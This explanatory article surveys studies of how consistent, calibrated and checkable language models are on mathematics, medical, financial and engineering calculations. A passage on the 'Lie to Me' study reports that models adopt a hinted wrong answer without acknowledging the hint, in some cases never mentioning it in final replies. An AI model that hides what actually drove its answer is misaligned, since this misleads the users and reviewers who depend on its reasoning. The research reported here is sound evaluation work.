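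The two Qwen models trained for mathematics are a clear exception. On the hardest problems in MATH-500, the 72B version scored 71.6% with one answer, compared with 65.7% for the 7B version. Over 16 answers, however, the 7B version led by 57.6% to 46.0%, so a buyer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen the less consistent model. The 72B version was also unusually sensitive to sampling settings such as temperature, which may explain part of its inconsistency.

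DeepSeek-R1's score fell by the smallest proportion, but not every model trained to reason at length was consistent. The score of QwQ 32B Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, fell from 72.7% to 40.1%.

Contamination, where test data gets into the training data, can raise a model's score without making the model more consistent. Liu's team trained versions of Qwen2.5 7B on 200,000 mathematics problems, some with added test data repeated 6 to 16 times. The gap between the single-answer score and the score over 16 answers was 5 points without the test data. Adding it raised the single-answer score but widened the gap to 18–26 points. A large gap could therefore be a sign of contamination, although hard questions also produce one.

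These models are also old, and newer results on consistency come mostly from longer tasks than word problems. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven current models on 45 auditing tasks, eight times each. The best model succeeded in 69% of its attempts, but it completed only 44% of the tasks correctly all eight times. If every task had been equally hard for it and the attempts had been independent, the 44% would have been about 5%. So the model was much more like Model A than Model B, with many tasks it could nearly always do and others it usually failed.

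Models with the same average score differed in how many tasks they got right every time. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both averaged 29%, but GLM-5.2 got about seven of the 45 tasks (16%) right every time, while Kimi K3 got none right every time. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 44% and got 18% of the tasks right every time, while GPT-5.6 Terra averaged 40% and got 7% right every time. With so few tasks, the difference between 18% and 7% could be chance.

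Consistency can also account for most of the difference between a weaker model and a stronger one. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested two models, Luna and the stronger Sol, three times each on diagnosing the causes of faults. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher with Sol, depending on the method. But the share solved in some attempts and failed in others was 32% to 36% with Luna and only 7% or 8% with Sol. So most of the cases that Sol solved every time and Luna did not were ones that Luna solved some of the time. With one of the methods, Luna scored 62%, 69% and 76% in three passes over the same cases, so a tester who ran it only once could have reported any of those figures.

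## Can users tell which answers are wrong?

A wrong answer does most harm when the user believes it, so two models with the same accuracy can carry different risks. Suppose each solves 90 of 100 problems. On the other ten, one model replies that it can't work out the answer, so the user has to find those answers elsewhere. The other gives plausible wrong numbers, and the user doesn't know which of the 100 answers are wrong.

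Users who can predict which problems a model will get wrong can avoid those problems or double-check the answers. Otherwise, they have to recognize a wrong answer from a warning in the reply or a mistake in the working.

Models with nearly the same accuracy can differ in how predictable their errors are. In *KCSAT-ML*, Park, Kim and Kim (2026) tested models from 22 families on 339 mathematics questions from South Korea's college entrance exam, for which official figures show how many candidates answered wrongly. They checked whether each model's mistakes fell on the questions that candidates had found hard. Some models with nearly the same accuracy had almost opposite results on this measure. One missed questions that people also miss, while another solved the hardest questions but failed some that people find easy. A teacher who double-checked only the hard questions would catch most of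 the first model's mistakes but few of the second's.

The candidates' error rates only weakly predicted the models' errors. They explained 27% of the variation in average model accuracy between questions when the models answered directly, and 18% when the models reasoned first. This decline may be partly because the best reasoning models miss so few questions. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, for example, solved 99.4%.

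### Thirty-two models and two human studies

The best-known study on this subject, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024), tested 32 models from 2020 to 2023: ten GPT models, ten of Meta's LLaMA models and twelve from the open BLOOM project. Some were trained only to continue text, and others were also trained to follow instructions, in some cases with human feedback.

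By "reliable" the researchers meant that a model's errors follow a pattern that people can understand and plan around. A model can become less reliable in this sense while getting more answers right. They used five tasks:

| Task | Example | What made an item harder |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 24427 + 7120 | more carrying |
| Anagrams | turn "efe" into a word | more letters |
| Cities | name the largest city within 98 km of Altea | a less well-known city |
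| Science | multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | human ratings of difficulty |
| Transforming text | find the domain in an email address | longer text and more changes |

The sums had numbers of up to 100 digits. For each task, the team wrote 15 natural phrasings of the request and gave the models every item in all 15. This produced about 4.2 million answers, which a program sorted into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant answers included refusals, evasive replies and text that didn't answer the question.

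The participants in the two human studies were mostly non-experts. In one, they judged how hard the items were, and the researchers used these judgments to place every item on a scale from 0 to 100, where the score is the percentage of people expected to fail it. The sum in the table scored 35, and adding a 20-digit number to a 22-digit one scored 99. In the other, participants labelled each model output correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure.

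### Fewer non-answers, more wrong answers

Larger and instruction-trained models gave more correct answers. Accuracy generally fell as the difficulty people expected rose, so their expectations were somewhat useful. But at almost every level of difficulty, users could not rely on the answers. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even on the easiest items, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly on medium and hard ones. The one clear exception was GPT-4's performance on science questions of low to medium difficulty, which it answered almost perfectly.

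Wrong answers also took the place of avoidant ones. To measure this, Zhou and colleagues calculated what share of a model's failures were wrong answers:

share = incorrect / (incorrect + avoidant)

Suppose an early model gets 40 of 100 items right, avoids 50 and gets 10 wrong. Wrong answers make up 10 of the 60 items it didn't get right, or 17%. A later model gets 70 right, avoids 2 and gets 28 wrong, so the share rises to 28 of 30, or 93%. In this invented example, accuracy rises by 30 points while the number of wrong answers almost triples. In the GPT family, avoidance fell sharply from the smallest GPT-3 model to text-davinci-003 and had almost disappeared in GPT-4.

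Avoidance would still be useful if models avoided the items they were likely to fail. With few exceptions, they didn't avoid hard items noticeably more often than easy ones. Human checkers did little to make up for this, because they often accepted wrong answers as correct. This mistake was rare only for easy sums and a wider range of anagrams, where checking an answer is simple.

Rewording a request affected the instruction-trained models less than the others, but even the instruction-trained models answered some items correctly with one phrasing and incorrectly with another.

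The study's title presents both size and training as causes of unreliability. BLOOM and LLaMA 2 include models of the same size with and without instruction training, so the team could compare the two causes. The instruction-trained versions avoided far fewer questions and gave far more wrong answers. Scale had a smaller effect. Among models without instruction training, both right and wrong answers became more common as the computation used for training increased.

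### Objections and a reply

Several outside experts praised the work but questioned how far it applied to newer models. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024), Pablo Haya Coll pointed out that *Nature* published the paper 15 months after receiving it in June 2023. By then OpenAI had released its first reasoning models. He tried the paper's examples on one of them, o1-preview, and found it much better on problems that GPT-4 had failed. Andreas Kaltenbrunner objected that anagrams, sums and geography are unusually hard for language models and that few people use the models for such tasks. Josep Curto noted that the human participants weren't experts.

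Much of the early models' avoidance was text that nobody could interpret as an answer, so it doesn't show that the models had recognized their limits. It was still safer for users than a wrong answer, because a reply without an answer can't mislead them about what the answer is.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues published a follow-up document with examples from o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. In one, o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". Llama 3.1 405B solved a very hard sum and got a much simpler one wrong. On some of the hardest items, the o1 models reasoned for more than 100 seconds and then gave a wrong answer without any warning. The researchers call these examples anecdotal. The examples show that such failures still happened, but not how often. Haya Coll's informal test has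 the same weakness.

### Do current models still fail easy problems?

Recent models still fail at tasks that most people find easy, though the best models rarely do. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 short tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The tasks form 136 groups of four similar versions. Four people tried one version from each group, usually taking about a minute, and the researchers kept the group only if at least three of them succeeded.

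The five best models got 96% to 98% of the tasks right on a single try, while individual people averaged 90.8% on the versions people tried. But the same models solved all four versions in a group, four times each, for an average of only 85.8% of the groups. A user who has seen a model solve one version therefore can't assume that it will solve the next.

These rates make models look less reliable on easy problems in general than they are, because the researchers chose tasks that at least one of several earlier models had failed. The rates also provide little evidence about calculation, since only 12 of the 544 tasks are basic arithmetic and 73% of the wrong answers came from tasks that involve a picture. Extra reasoning removed many more of the errors on text and symbolic tasks than on picture tasks.

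On some tasks, how hard people find a problem is a fairly good guide to whether a reasoning model will fail on it. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared people and models on 160 problems that ask for the most plausible explanation. People averaged 82.5% on the problems that DeepSeek-R1 solved and 47.8% on those it failed. Across all the models, the correlation between human and model accuracy was 0.67. The correlation was weaker in the Korean exam, at about 0.42 (18% of variation explained). So a user who double-checks whatever seems hard will probably catch more errors on the explanation problems than on mathematics.

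### Does a model's confidence point to its errors?

If a model's confidence were lower for wrong answers, it would help users spot errors better than their own guesses do. Testers can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, or use the probability it assigns to its answer. A model is well calibrated if its answers at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

*Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a test on a graduate economics exam, asked models to rate the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 10 without solving it. The models could identify the hardest problems, but for the rest, their ratings were almost unrelated to whether they solved the problem. The researchers also added misleading details to the problems, which hurt performance most where a model had rated the original problem as easy. A user who checked only the answers to problems the model rated as hard would have missed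 many of these errors.

Confidence can also differ between models of the same family. Companies often replace a large model with a smaller, cheaper one from the same family once the smaller one is nearly as accurate. Rai, Kothari and colleagues (2025), in *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent*, asked whether users could trust both in the same way. They fine-tuned Llama 2 models of three sizes on two tasks. The first was to classify whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the second was to identify whether two questions mean the same thing.

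| Task | Size | Accuracy (%) | Average stated confidence (%) | Average probability of the chosen answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing sentences | 7B | 85.5 | 99.0 | 84.9 |
| Comparing sentences | 13B | 88.3 | 98.7 | 83.2 |
| Comparing sentences | 70B | 91.1 | 89.8 | 80.2 |
| Matching questions | 7B | 89.0 | 99.0 | 90.4 |
| Matching questions | 13B | 89.1 | 98.8 | 90.7 |
| Matching questions | 70B | 92.3 | 93.8 | 92.1 |

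The 7B and 13B models gave an average confidence of about 99%, but more than one in ten of their answers were wrong. The 7B model gave a confidence of 90% or more for practically every answer. If a company had a person check every answer with a confidence below 90%, that person would check almost none of the 7B model's answers, but nearly half of the 70B model's answers on the sentence task.

The probabilities give a different picture. To measure calibration, Rai and colleagues sorted the answers into groups by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight:

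calibration error = Σ (answers in the group / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

On the sentence task, the calibration error was 0.110 for the 70B model and 0.013 for the 7B model, because the largest model was right more often than its probabilities implied. On the question task, the 70B model had the lowest calibration error, 0.005 compared with 0.014. Size therefore didn't determine calibration, and a model well calibrated on one task could be poorly calibrated on another.

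The team also estimated which three words in each input most influenced each model's answer. On the sentence task, the 7B and 70B models' lists overlapped by 0.19 under one method and 0.34 under another, where 1 means identical lists and 0.2 means one shared word out of three. Both methods are known to be unstable, and the study didn't compare models of the same size with each other, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to size. The models are also old, and the tasks involved no calculations. The results are a reason to check a smaller model's confidence before relying on it, but they don't show what that check would find for numerical problems.

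### Admitting that there is no answer

A model that always produces a number is especially risky when a question leaves out necessary information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions from 20 datasets. Many of the questions had no definite answer because of missing details, false premises or unknown facts. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer. Training models to reason made them worse at declining, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects that such training concentrates on.

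This fits Golsefid's results on altered word problems, where the small Phi-4-mini handled unanswerable questions better than three stronger models. Training on problems with known solutions is a likely cause, because it rewards right answers but not pointing out that a question has no answer.

Reasoning models may often have the information they need to decline to answer unsolvable problems. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that these models' internal activations differ between solvable and unsolvable problems, even when the reply doesn't mention any difficulty. If so, developers could get models to decline more reliably without first making them better at mathematics.

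Signs of doubt in the working might also warn a user. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) found that on one set of visual puzzles, wrong solutions contained 0.43 more hedging expressions per 1,000 characters than right ones. On a set of logic problems, wrong solutions were instead more repetitive and used a narrower vocabulary. A user would have to know which sign applies to their task, and the difference in hedging is so small that it is not much help in judging a single answer.

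### When the answer depends on the written steps

Written working gives users more to check than a number alone, but it is a less reliable guide to errors when the number doesn't come from the working, as is sometimes the case. Wei and colleagues read 50 right answers and found faulty working in two. With such a small sample, the true share could be from about 1% to 13%.

Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, tested how much a model's answers depend on the steps written before them. The task is to keep track of four letters in four boxes. If the boxes hold A B C D, swapping boxes 1 and 2 gives B A C D, and then swapping boxes 2 and 3 gives B C A D. Xin altered one line of a written solution, for example by changing B A C D to D A C B, and had the model continue. A model that uses the altered line ends with D C A B, while one that doesn't still reaches B C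 A D.

Xin ran this test on 25 open-weight models with up to 14B parameters. The table shows the 11 instruction-trained models from three families. The middle column is the share of unaltered solutions that were correct up to the point where Xin would have made the change:

| Model | Correct steps (%) | Continued from the altered line (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 22.5 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 93.4 | 85.4 |
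| Qwen3 4B | 96.2 | 91.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 88.8 | 94.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 99.9 | 99.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 39.6 | 26.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 93.7 | 85.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.8 | 98.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14.6 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 28.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.2 | 72.5 |

The larger models in each family followed the altered line more often, until the rate approached 100%. Much of the increase comes from ability, because a model that can't carry out the swaps can't follow the altered line correctly. But even on problems where the model's own steps had been right, Qwen3 0.6B followed the change 43.5% of the time, compared with 99.6% for Qwen3 14B.

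Without written steps, even the capable models did no better than chance on problems with four or more swaps. No model returned to the correct sequence after a change in more than 6% of cases. On a task like this, a checker who finds a wrong step can therefore be fairly sure that the answer is wrong too. However, the evidence comes from a single artificial task, and Xin kept the Qwen3 models' reasoning mode off.

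### When the answer comes first

Models sometimes keep reasoning long after their answer has stopped changing. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a small program, called a probe, to predict a model's final answer from its internal values as it reasoned. They compared the probe with another language model that could read only the text written so far.

On MMLU, where many questions mainly test recall, the probe could often predict the answer well before the text revealed it. In 215 of 522 replies from DeepSeek-R1, the probe predicted the final answer with at least 90% confidence from the first step to the last. On harder graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's answer became clear gradually, at about the same rate in the text as in the probe's predictions.

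The written reasoning sometimes changed the outcome on MMLU too. In a question about Python 3, the probe at first favored the answer that would be right for Python 2. It switched only after the model had noted the difference between the versions in its reasoning, at step 38.

The probe's early predictions on MMLU were more accurate for larger models. They were near chance for a 1.5B model and best for the 671B DeepSeek-R1, with little difference between the 7B, 14B and 32B models. Boppana and colleagues suggest that larger models can answer more of the questions from the start, so the task is easier for them. The smaller models were also trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, so they differed from it in training as well as size.

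### When the working leaves out the real reason

A model's written reasoning can also leave out an outside influence on its answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one pointing to a wrong answer. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favored that answer, and another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the suggested answer. A language model then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

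The models acknowledged hints in 69.7% of cases, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. In a linear fit, the logarithm of active parameters explained only 7% of this variation. QwQ 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B are the same size, but QwQ acknowledged hints 56.3% of the time and OLMo 81.0%. A dozen models from nine families are too few to rule out a moderate effect of size. The scores also depended on the method of judging, and Qwen3.5 27B rose from 68.3% to 98.9% under a different one.

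Users who see only the final reply may learn much less than users who can also read the reasoning. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%.

### Why size has different effects

These results are compatible because the tasks require different things of the written reasoning. The box problems take more steps than the models can do without writing, so the answer has to come from the text, and a more capable model uses that text more consistently. Many MMLU questions need no written steps, and a larger model can more often answer them from what it has learned. A model can also use a professor's opinion without mentioning it and still write a complete argument for the answer. Young's results suggest that whether a model mentions the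 opinion depends more on training than on size.

On Xin's shortest problems, which have only two swaps, the instruction-trained Qwen3 models answered correctly without written steps 9% of the time at 0.6B and 58% at 14B. As models become able to solve longer problems without written steps, their answers may depend less on the steps they do write. This has probably already happened on school word problems with the Qwen flagship that Ariel's team tested, which rarely needs written steps to solve them.

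Altering a step also affects a word problem differently from the box task. Xin cites a 2026 study of 13 models by Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, who inserted errors into mathematical working and found that larger models lost much less accuracy than smaller ones. A capable model can recover by recalculating from the numbers in the question. A wrong step in a large model's working is therefore weaker evidence of a wrong answer in mathematics than in the box task.

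Readers can use the working to check a numerical answer even if the model didn't need it. If every step of the kennel solution follows from the question and the arithmetic is right, 147 is correct however the model arrived at it. Readers have to compare the steps with the question because correct sums can still leave out the number of dogs. If a model took a wrong total from a hint in the prompt, it would have to write a false step, skip one or contradict its own working to reach that total, and a careful reader could find the fault without knowing about the hint.

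## How far do test scores carry over to calculations in applied work?

A reader can check the kennel solution against the question because the question contains everything needed to solve it, which is rare in applied problems. To work out a drug dose, for example, a model has to supply the formula, find the patient's current weight in a long record, convert the units and round the way the hospital does.

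A high score on school problems is a poor guide to accuracy in applied calculations. In Verma's tests, Qwen3 8B solved 93% of the school problems in GSM8K. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model solved only 31.6% of medical calculations when asked to work through them step by step.

### The arithmetic is often easy

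*FinanceReasoning* (2025), a collection of 2,238 financial problems, includes one about a hedge fund that starts the year with $120 million and earns 35%. The fund charges a management fee of 2% of its year-end value, plus an incentive fee of 20% of any gain above a 5% minimum return. The task is to calculate the investor's gain after fees.

1. The fund is worth 120 × 1.35 = 162 million dollars at the end of the year.
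2. The management fee is 2% of that, or 3.24 million, which leaves 158.76 million.
3. A 5% return would have brought the fund to 126 million, so the gain above it is 158.76 − 126 = 32.76 million.
4. The incentive fee is 20% of that, or 6.552 million.
5. The investor gains 158.76 − 6.552 − 120 = 32.21 million, rounded to two decimal places.

Each step is school arithmetic. The hard part is applying the incentive fee to what is left after the management fee. A model that applied it before deducting the management fee would get 31.56 million, about 2% too low.

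Whether a model loses a mark for that mistake depends on how much error the test allows. *FinanceReasoning* accepts answers within 0.2% of the stored answer, so it would mark 31.56 wrong. Other tests in finance and medicine accept answers within 5%, so a model can use the wrong formula and still get the mark.

Applied tests also contain many faulty items. *FinanceReasoning* rechecked 200 problems from an older collection, FinanceMath, and changed 60 of them, 15 because the stored answer was wrong and 45 because the question was unclear. On the original items, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 led DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model it was built from, by 12.5 points. On the corrected items with stricter marking, it led by 24 points, so the faults and loose marking had hidden about half of the gap.

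### Fifty-five medical calculators

Doctors use standard formulas and scoring rules, called medical calculators, to estimate things like kidney function or the risk of a heart attack. MedCalc-Bench tests models on 55 of them, with 20 patient notes for each. To count as correct, a result from a formula has to be within 5% of the reference answer, while a score has to match exactly.

One note describes an 87-year-old man who weighs 48 kilograms and has 1.4 milligrams of creatinine, a waste product, per decilitre of blood. The model has to calculate how fast his kidneys clear it. The standard formula gives (140 − 87) × 48 / (72 × 1.4) = 25.24 millilitres a minute. The model has to supply the formula and choose which weight to use. Under the question's instructions, a patient heavier than his ideal weight needs an adjusted weight, but this man is lighter than his ideal weight, so the model should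 use his actual weight.

Zhong and colleagues tried several ways of getting answers from Qwen3 8B on a corrected version of the test:

| Method | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 14.0 |
| Request for step-by-step working | 31.6 |
| One worked example | 62.7 |
| Fine-tuning on this kind of problem | 69.5 |
| Fine-tuning to find the inputs, with a program doing the calculation | 86.7 |

One worked example doubled the score, although examples hardly help recent models on GSM8K. The example probably helped because it showed the model the formula.

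*MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) tested this explanation by putting the formula or scoring rules in the prompt. The accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a model from Z.ai, rose from 51.9% to 81.5%. The accuracy of GLM-4.7 rose from 36.0% to 85.5% on a quarter of the problems. Further instructions on how to work through the problem changed the scores by at most 1.5 points. Both models could also run code and may have done so for some answers.

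He then gave the 198 problems that GLM-4.6V still failed to a stronger model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, which solved 140. He judged that 19 of the other 58 failures were due to faults in the test and 10 were too unclear to classify, which left 29 likely mistakes by the model. He estimates that remembering the formula accounts for about 30 points of the test's difficulty, arithmetic for 5 to 13, and finding the right figures in the note for 3 to 5.

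The last estimate is probably too low for small models. In the best setup that Zhong and colleagues tried, Qwen3 8B had been fine-tuned specifically to find the figures, but wrong inputs still caused errors in 80 of the 1,100 answers (7%).

Size seems to matter less than expected when models have to recall the formulas. Krohn-Grimberghe lists 34.8% as the best score from prompting alone on the corrected test, reached by DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Qwen3 8B scored only 3 points lower, although DeepSeek-R1 has more than 80 times as many parameters. The testers used different prompts, so the comparison is rough. Two models of the same size differed widely when given one worked example, with Qwen3 8B scoring 62.7% and Llama 3.1 8B scoring 38.4%. That gap is 24 points, compared with about 8 on GSM8K.

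Training can make up for some of this. *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (2025) describes a test with more than 700 medical calculation tasks and a program for training models on them. A 32B Qwen2.5 model trained this way got the best results at the time on both the new test and MedCalc-Bench.

Real cases are harder than these tests in that, as *MedCalc-Pro* (2026) points out, a patient often needs several calculators and the doctor may not say which. Its 2,268 problems include some where the model has to choose the calculator and some where one calculator's result goes into another. Scores on tests that name the calculator are therefore likely to overstate how well models would do such work.

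### Finance and engineering

*FinChain* (2025) has 2,900 problems on 58 financial topics. Each topic has five templates, and each template is filled in ten times. In one template, the model must calculate the tax a company paid during the year from its tax expense and the tax it still owed at the start and end. If the expense is $40,000 and the amount owed rose from $6,000 to $9,000, the company paid $37,000, because $3,000 of the expense is still unpaid. A model that adds the $3,000 instead of subtracting it gets $43,000.

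The gap between small and large models on *FinChain* is much closer to the gap on competition mathematics than to the gap on GSM8K. These are the scores of three models that Vals AI had also tested on MATH-500:

| Model | FinChain (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.7 | 44.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 80.3 | 94.8 |
| GPT-5 | 82.0 | 96.0 |

GPT-5 led Llama 3.1 8B by 49 points on the finance problems and 52 on MATH-500. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B was only about 10 points behind GPT-4o, so a buyer who looked at that test alone would have expected Llama 3.1 8B to make far better financial calculations than it did. GPT-5 Mini scored nearly the same as GPT-5 on both tests in the table.

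Here too, size explained only part of the difference in scores. Qwen2.5 7B scored 65.4%, twice as high as Llama 3.1 8B. Five 7B or 8B models trained specifically for finance scored between 25% and 53%, all below the general-purpose Qwen model.

The scores of reasoning models on this test are less trustworthy. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29.0%, compared with 84% for DeepSeek's ordinary models. The testers limited replies to 4,096 tokens, and R1 probably reached that limit before finishing many of its answers. The same may have happened to Qwen3 8B, which scored 32.3%.

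Smaller models lost more accuracy as problems became longer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse on the advanced problems than on the basic ones, but the accuracy of two 7B models, Mathstral and Fin-R1, fell much more steeply, as would happen if errors compounded. In a review of 200 problems, GPT-5 Mini made few mistakes, mostly in arithmetic or in applying a financial concept, while a 7B finance model also invented information and gave answers in unusable formats.

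Models' accuracy is sensitive to the particular numbers in engineering problems, as it is in school problems. Mondorf and colleagues ran their logic-preserving difficulty scaling, the search for versions of a problem that a model gets wrong, on 100 templates from FinChain and 100 from EngTrace, which covers chemical, electrical and mechanical engineering. Accuracy fell on both sets as the search went on.

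### Good working from a wrong premise

A model can also reason well from a false premise about the subject. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave 14 models 3,076 medical questions, mostly from licensing and entrance exams. Few of these require calculation, but they show what happens when a model lacks the knowledge it needs.

In one example, a smaller and a larger Qwen model answered the same anatomy question. Both wrote confident explanations of similar length and form. They differed on a single anatomical fact, and the smaller model's answer was wrong because of it. According to Nananukul and Kejriwal, wrong answers in their tests typically took this form.

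Comparing the working with the question wouldn't reveal this error, because the question doesn't include the relevant fact. Only a reader who already knows the anatomy would notice it. Similarly, a reader would need to know the right formula to notice that a financial or medical calculation uses the wrong one, if the calculation is otherwise correct.

The larger model of each pair was 8.7 points more accurate on average. When the researchers hid the answer choices on the exam questions, the average gap grew from 10.1 points to 13.4. Testing Mistral's models only on GSM8K would have missed most of this difference. With a chain of thought, Mistral Large 3 beat Ministral 3 8B by 2.4 points on GSM8K. It won by 10.4 points on the medical questions, and by 15.9 with the choices hidden. People seldom have four possible answers to choose from when they bring a problem from work, so the gap with the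 choices hidden is more relevant to them.

Memorised questions don't seem to explain the larger models' lead. To test this, the researchers showed models only the answer choices and asked them to write the question. The best models produced a matching question about a quarter of the time. Models scored 7.4 points higher on questions they could reconstruct, but easier questions are probably also easier to guess from their choices. When only the larger model of a pair got a question right, it was less likely than usual to have reconstructed that question.

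### What code can and can't fix

If a model's errors are in arithmetic, a program can do the calculations instead. In 2022, an external calculator raised PaLM 540B's score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, by less than two points. Code should help more with medical formulas, because they contain logarithms and powers, which models often get slightly wrong.

The method that got Qwen3 8B to 86.7% on MedCalc-Bench divides the work between two models:

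1. GPT-5.5 looks up the rules of each calculator and writes a program for it.
2. The researchers run the program on eight solved examples. GPT-5.5 corrects any faults, in up to four rounds.
3. For each patient, Qwen3 8B reads the note and fills in the inputs.
4. The program calculates the answer.

The same 8B model scored 17 points lower when it was fine-tuned to do everything itself. The lookup and correction steps were also important. Accuracy was only 73.3% with programs that GPT-5.5 wrote without them.

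The full method still gave 146 wrong answers. In 80 of them, the program received a wrong input. For example, one patient was taking atorvastatin, a drug for high cholesterol, but the note did not mention high cholesterol. Qwen3 8B recorded that he didn't have it, so the program gave him a heart risk score of 4 instead of 5.

The other 66 errors came from program faults or from rules on matters such as rounding and dates, after the inputs had been found correctly. For example, a program that converts doses between steroid drugs checks whether the drug's name contains "cortisone" before it checks for "hydrocortisone". Because "hydrocortisone" contains "cortisone", the program treats hydrocortisone as cortisone, and it converted one patient's dose to 4.89 milligrams of dexamethasone instead of 6.03. It would make this mistake for every patient on hydrocortisone, whereas a language model might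 make such a mistake only occasionally.

People make such mistakes in programs too. Krohn-Grimberghe found more than 20 errors in the official MedCalc-Bench code that produces the stored answers. Because of one misspelled word, a score that should add points for liver disease added none.

Small error rates in reading single figures also add up over a whole calculation. Qwen3 8B filled in 97.5% of the inputs correctly, but a calculator needs about six inputs on average. If the mistakes were independent, 14% of patients would have at least one wrong input. Wrong inputs made only 7% of the answers wrong, probably because mistakes cluster in difficult notes and some of them don't change the result.

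Simply giving a model access to code is less dependable. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, gave many models a calculator and a way to run code on MedCalc-Bench. Some improved greatly, others hardly changed and a few got much worse. They then looked at problems that a model had solved without the tools and failed with them:

- Z.ai's GLM-4.7 had 219 such failures, and in nearly half of them its final answer was in a format the marking program couldn't read.
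- Hermes 4 14B had 339, and in 87% of them it never used the tools.
- Gemini 3 Pro Preview had only 44, but in 13 of them the tool returned the right answer and the model gave a different one.

Each model was tested only once in each condition, so some of these failures are ordinary variation between runs. But they suggest that a company should require the program's result to go straight into the answer. Zhong and colleagues' method does this, since the language model never handles the number after the program has run.

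Results in finance are similar. In *FinanceReasoning*, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 83.2% to 87.8% when it did the reasoning and a second model wrote the program. OpenAI's o1, which wrote its own programs, got the best score on the hard problems, 89.1%. The remaining mistakes included wrong formulas, which running a program does not correct.

### Voting and second opinions

In 2022, Google researchers had PaLM 540B answer each GSM8K problem many times and took the most common answer. Accuracy rose from 56.5% with a single answer to 74.4%. Such a large gain is possible only when a model often gives wrong answers that differ from one another, which is less true of current models on easy problems.

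If a model is 98% accurate and its errors are independent, a majority vote over three answers would reduce the errors in 1,000 problems from 20 to about one. Voting can't remove errors that recur, such as those that Kim and colleagues found on particular numbers.

Votes can also combine different models, which should make shared mistakes rarer. Nananukul and Kejriwal tried this on their medical questions. A vote among all twelve models in their main comparison scored 88.0%, slightly below the best single model's 88.3%. The best group of four reached 89.4% at about three times the price, but the researchers could pick that group only because they already knew the results. A vote among the six smaller models scored 85.1%, while the best of them scored 86.8% alone. When one model is clearly better than the rest, it is usually right on the questions where the others outvote it.

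The models also made many of the same mistakes. All twelve missed the same 107 questions, and on 94 of these at least eight gave the same wrong answer. A company that used one model to check another would see the two agree on such questions and accept the answer. But Claude Opus 5.5, another model, judged 65 of the test's 107 stored answers to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous, so in some cases the models may have agreed on a correct answer.

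A second model used as a checker is most useful for catching slips that it wouldn't make itself, such as a wrong sum or a figure copied from the wrong line, and least useful for catching a misconception that both models learned from similar training data. Giving the checker the official formula and the original document would help more than just asking it whether the answer looks right.

Companies that run an open-weight model on the same calculation every day could also use the distance measure from the search by Mondorf and colleagues to flag likely errors. A wrong answer from Llama 3.1 8B was farther from the correct ones than a right answer was 78% of the time on the engineering problems and 74% of the time on the finance problems. A measure of the model's own certainty scored only 55% and 54%, where chance would give 50%. The distance measure could help decide which answers a person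 should look at first, but it would still miss many errors.

### What a human reviewer needs

Participants in the study by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues often accepted wrong answers as correct, so reading the reply is not enough for human review. The reviewer also has to be able to trace each figure to its source.

Checking which figures a model used is difficult when they come from a large table. *RSAT* (Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy, 2026) tested small models, from 1B to 8B parameters, on questions about tables. When the models were asked to answer first and then list the cells they had used, on average only 13% of the replies were in a usable format, and for one 3B model only 0.4% were.

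They then trained the models to name the cells used at each step of the reasoning. Nearly all the replies became usable, and a reviewer could look up each cell. The citations also became more relevant, especially in larger models. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the named cells fully support the step, Llama 1B scored 0.48, Llama 3B 0.74 and Llama 8B 0.97.

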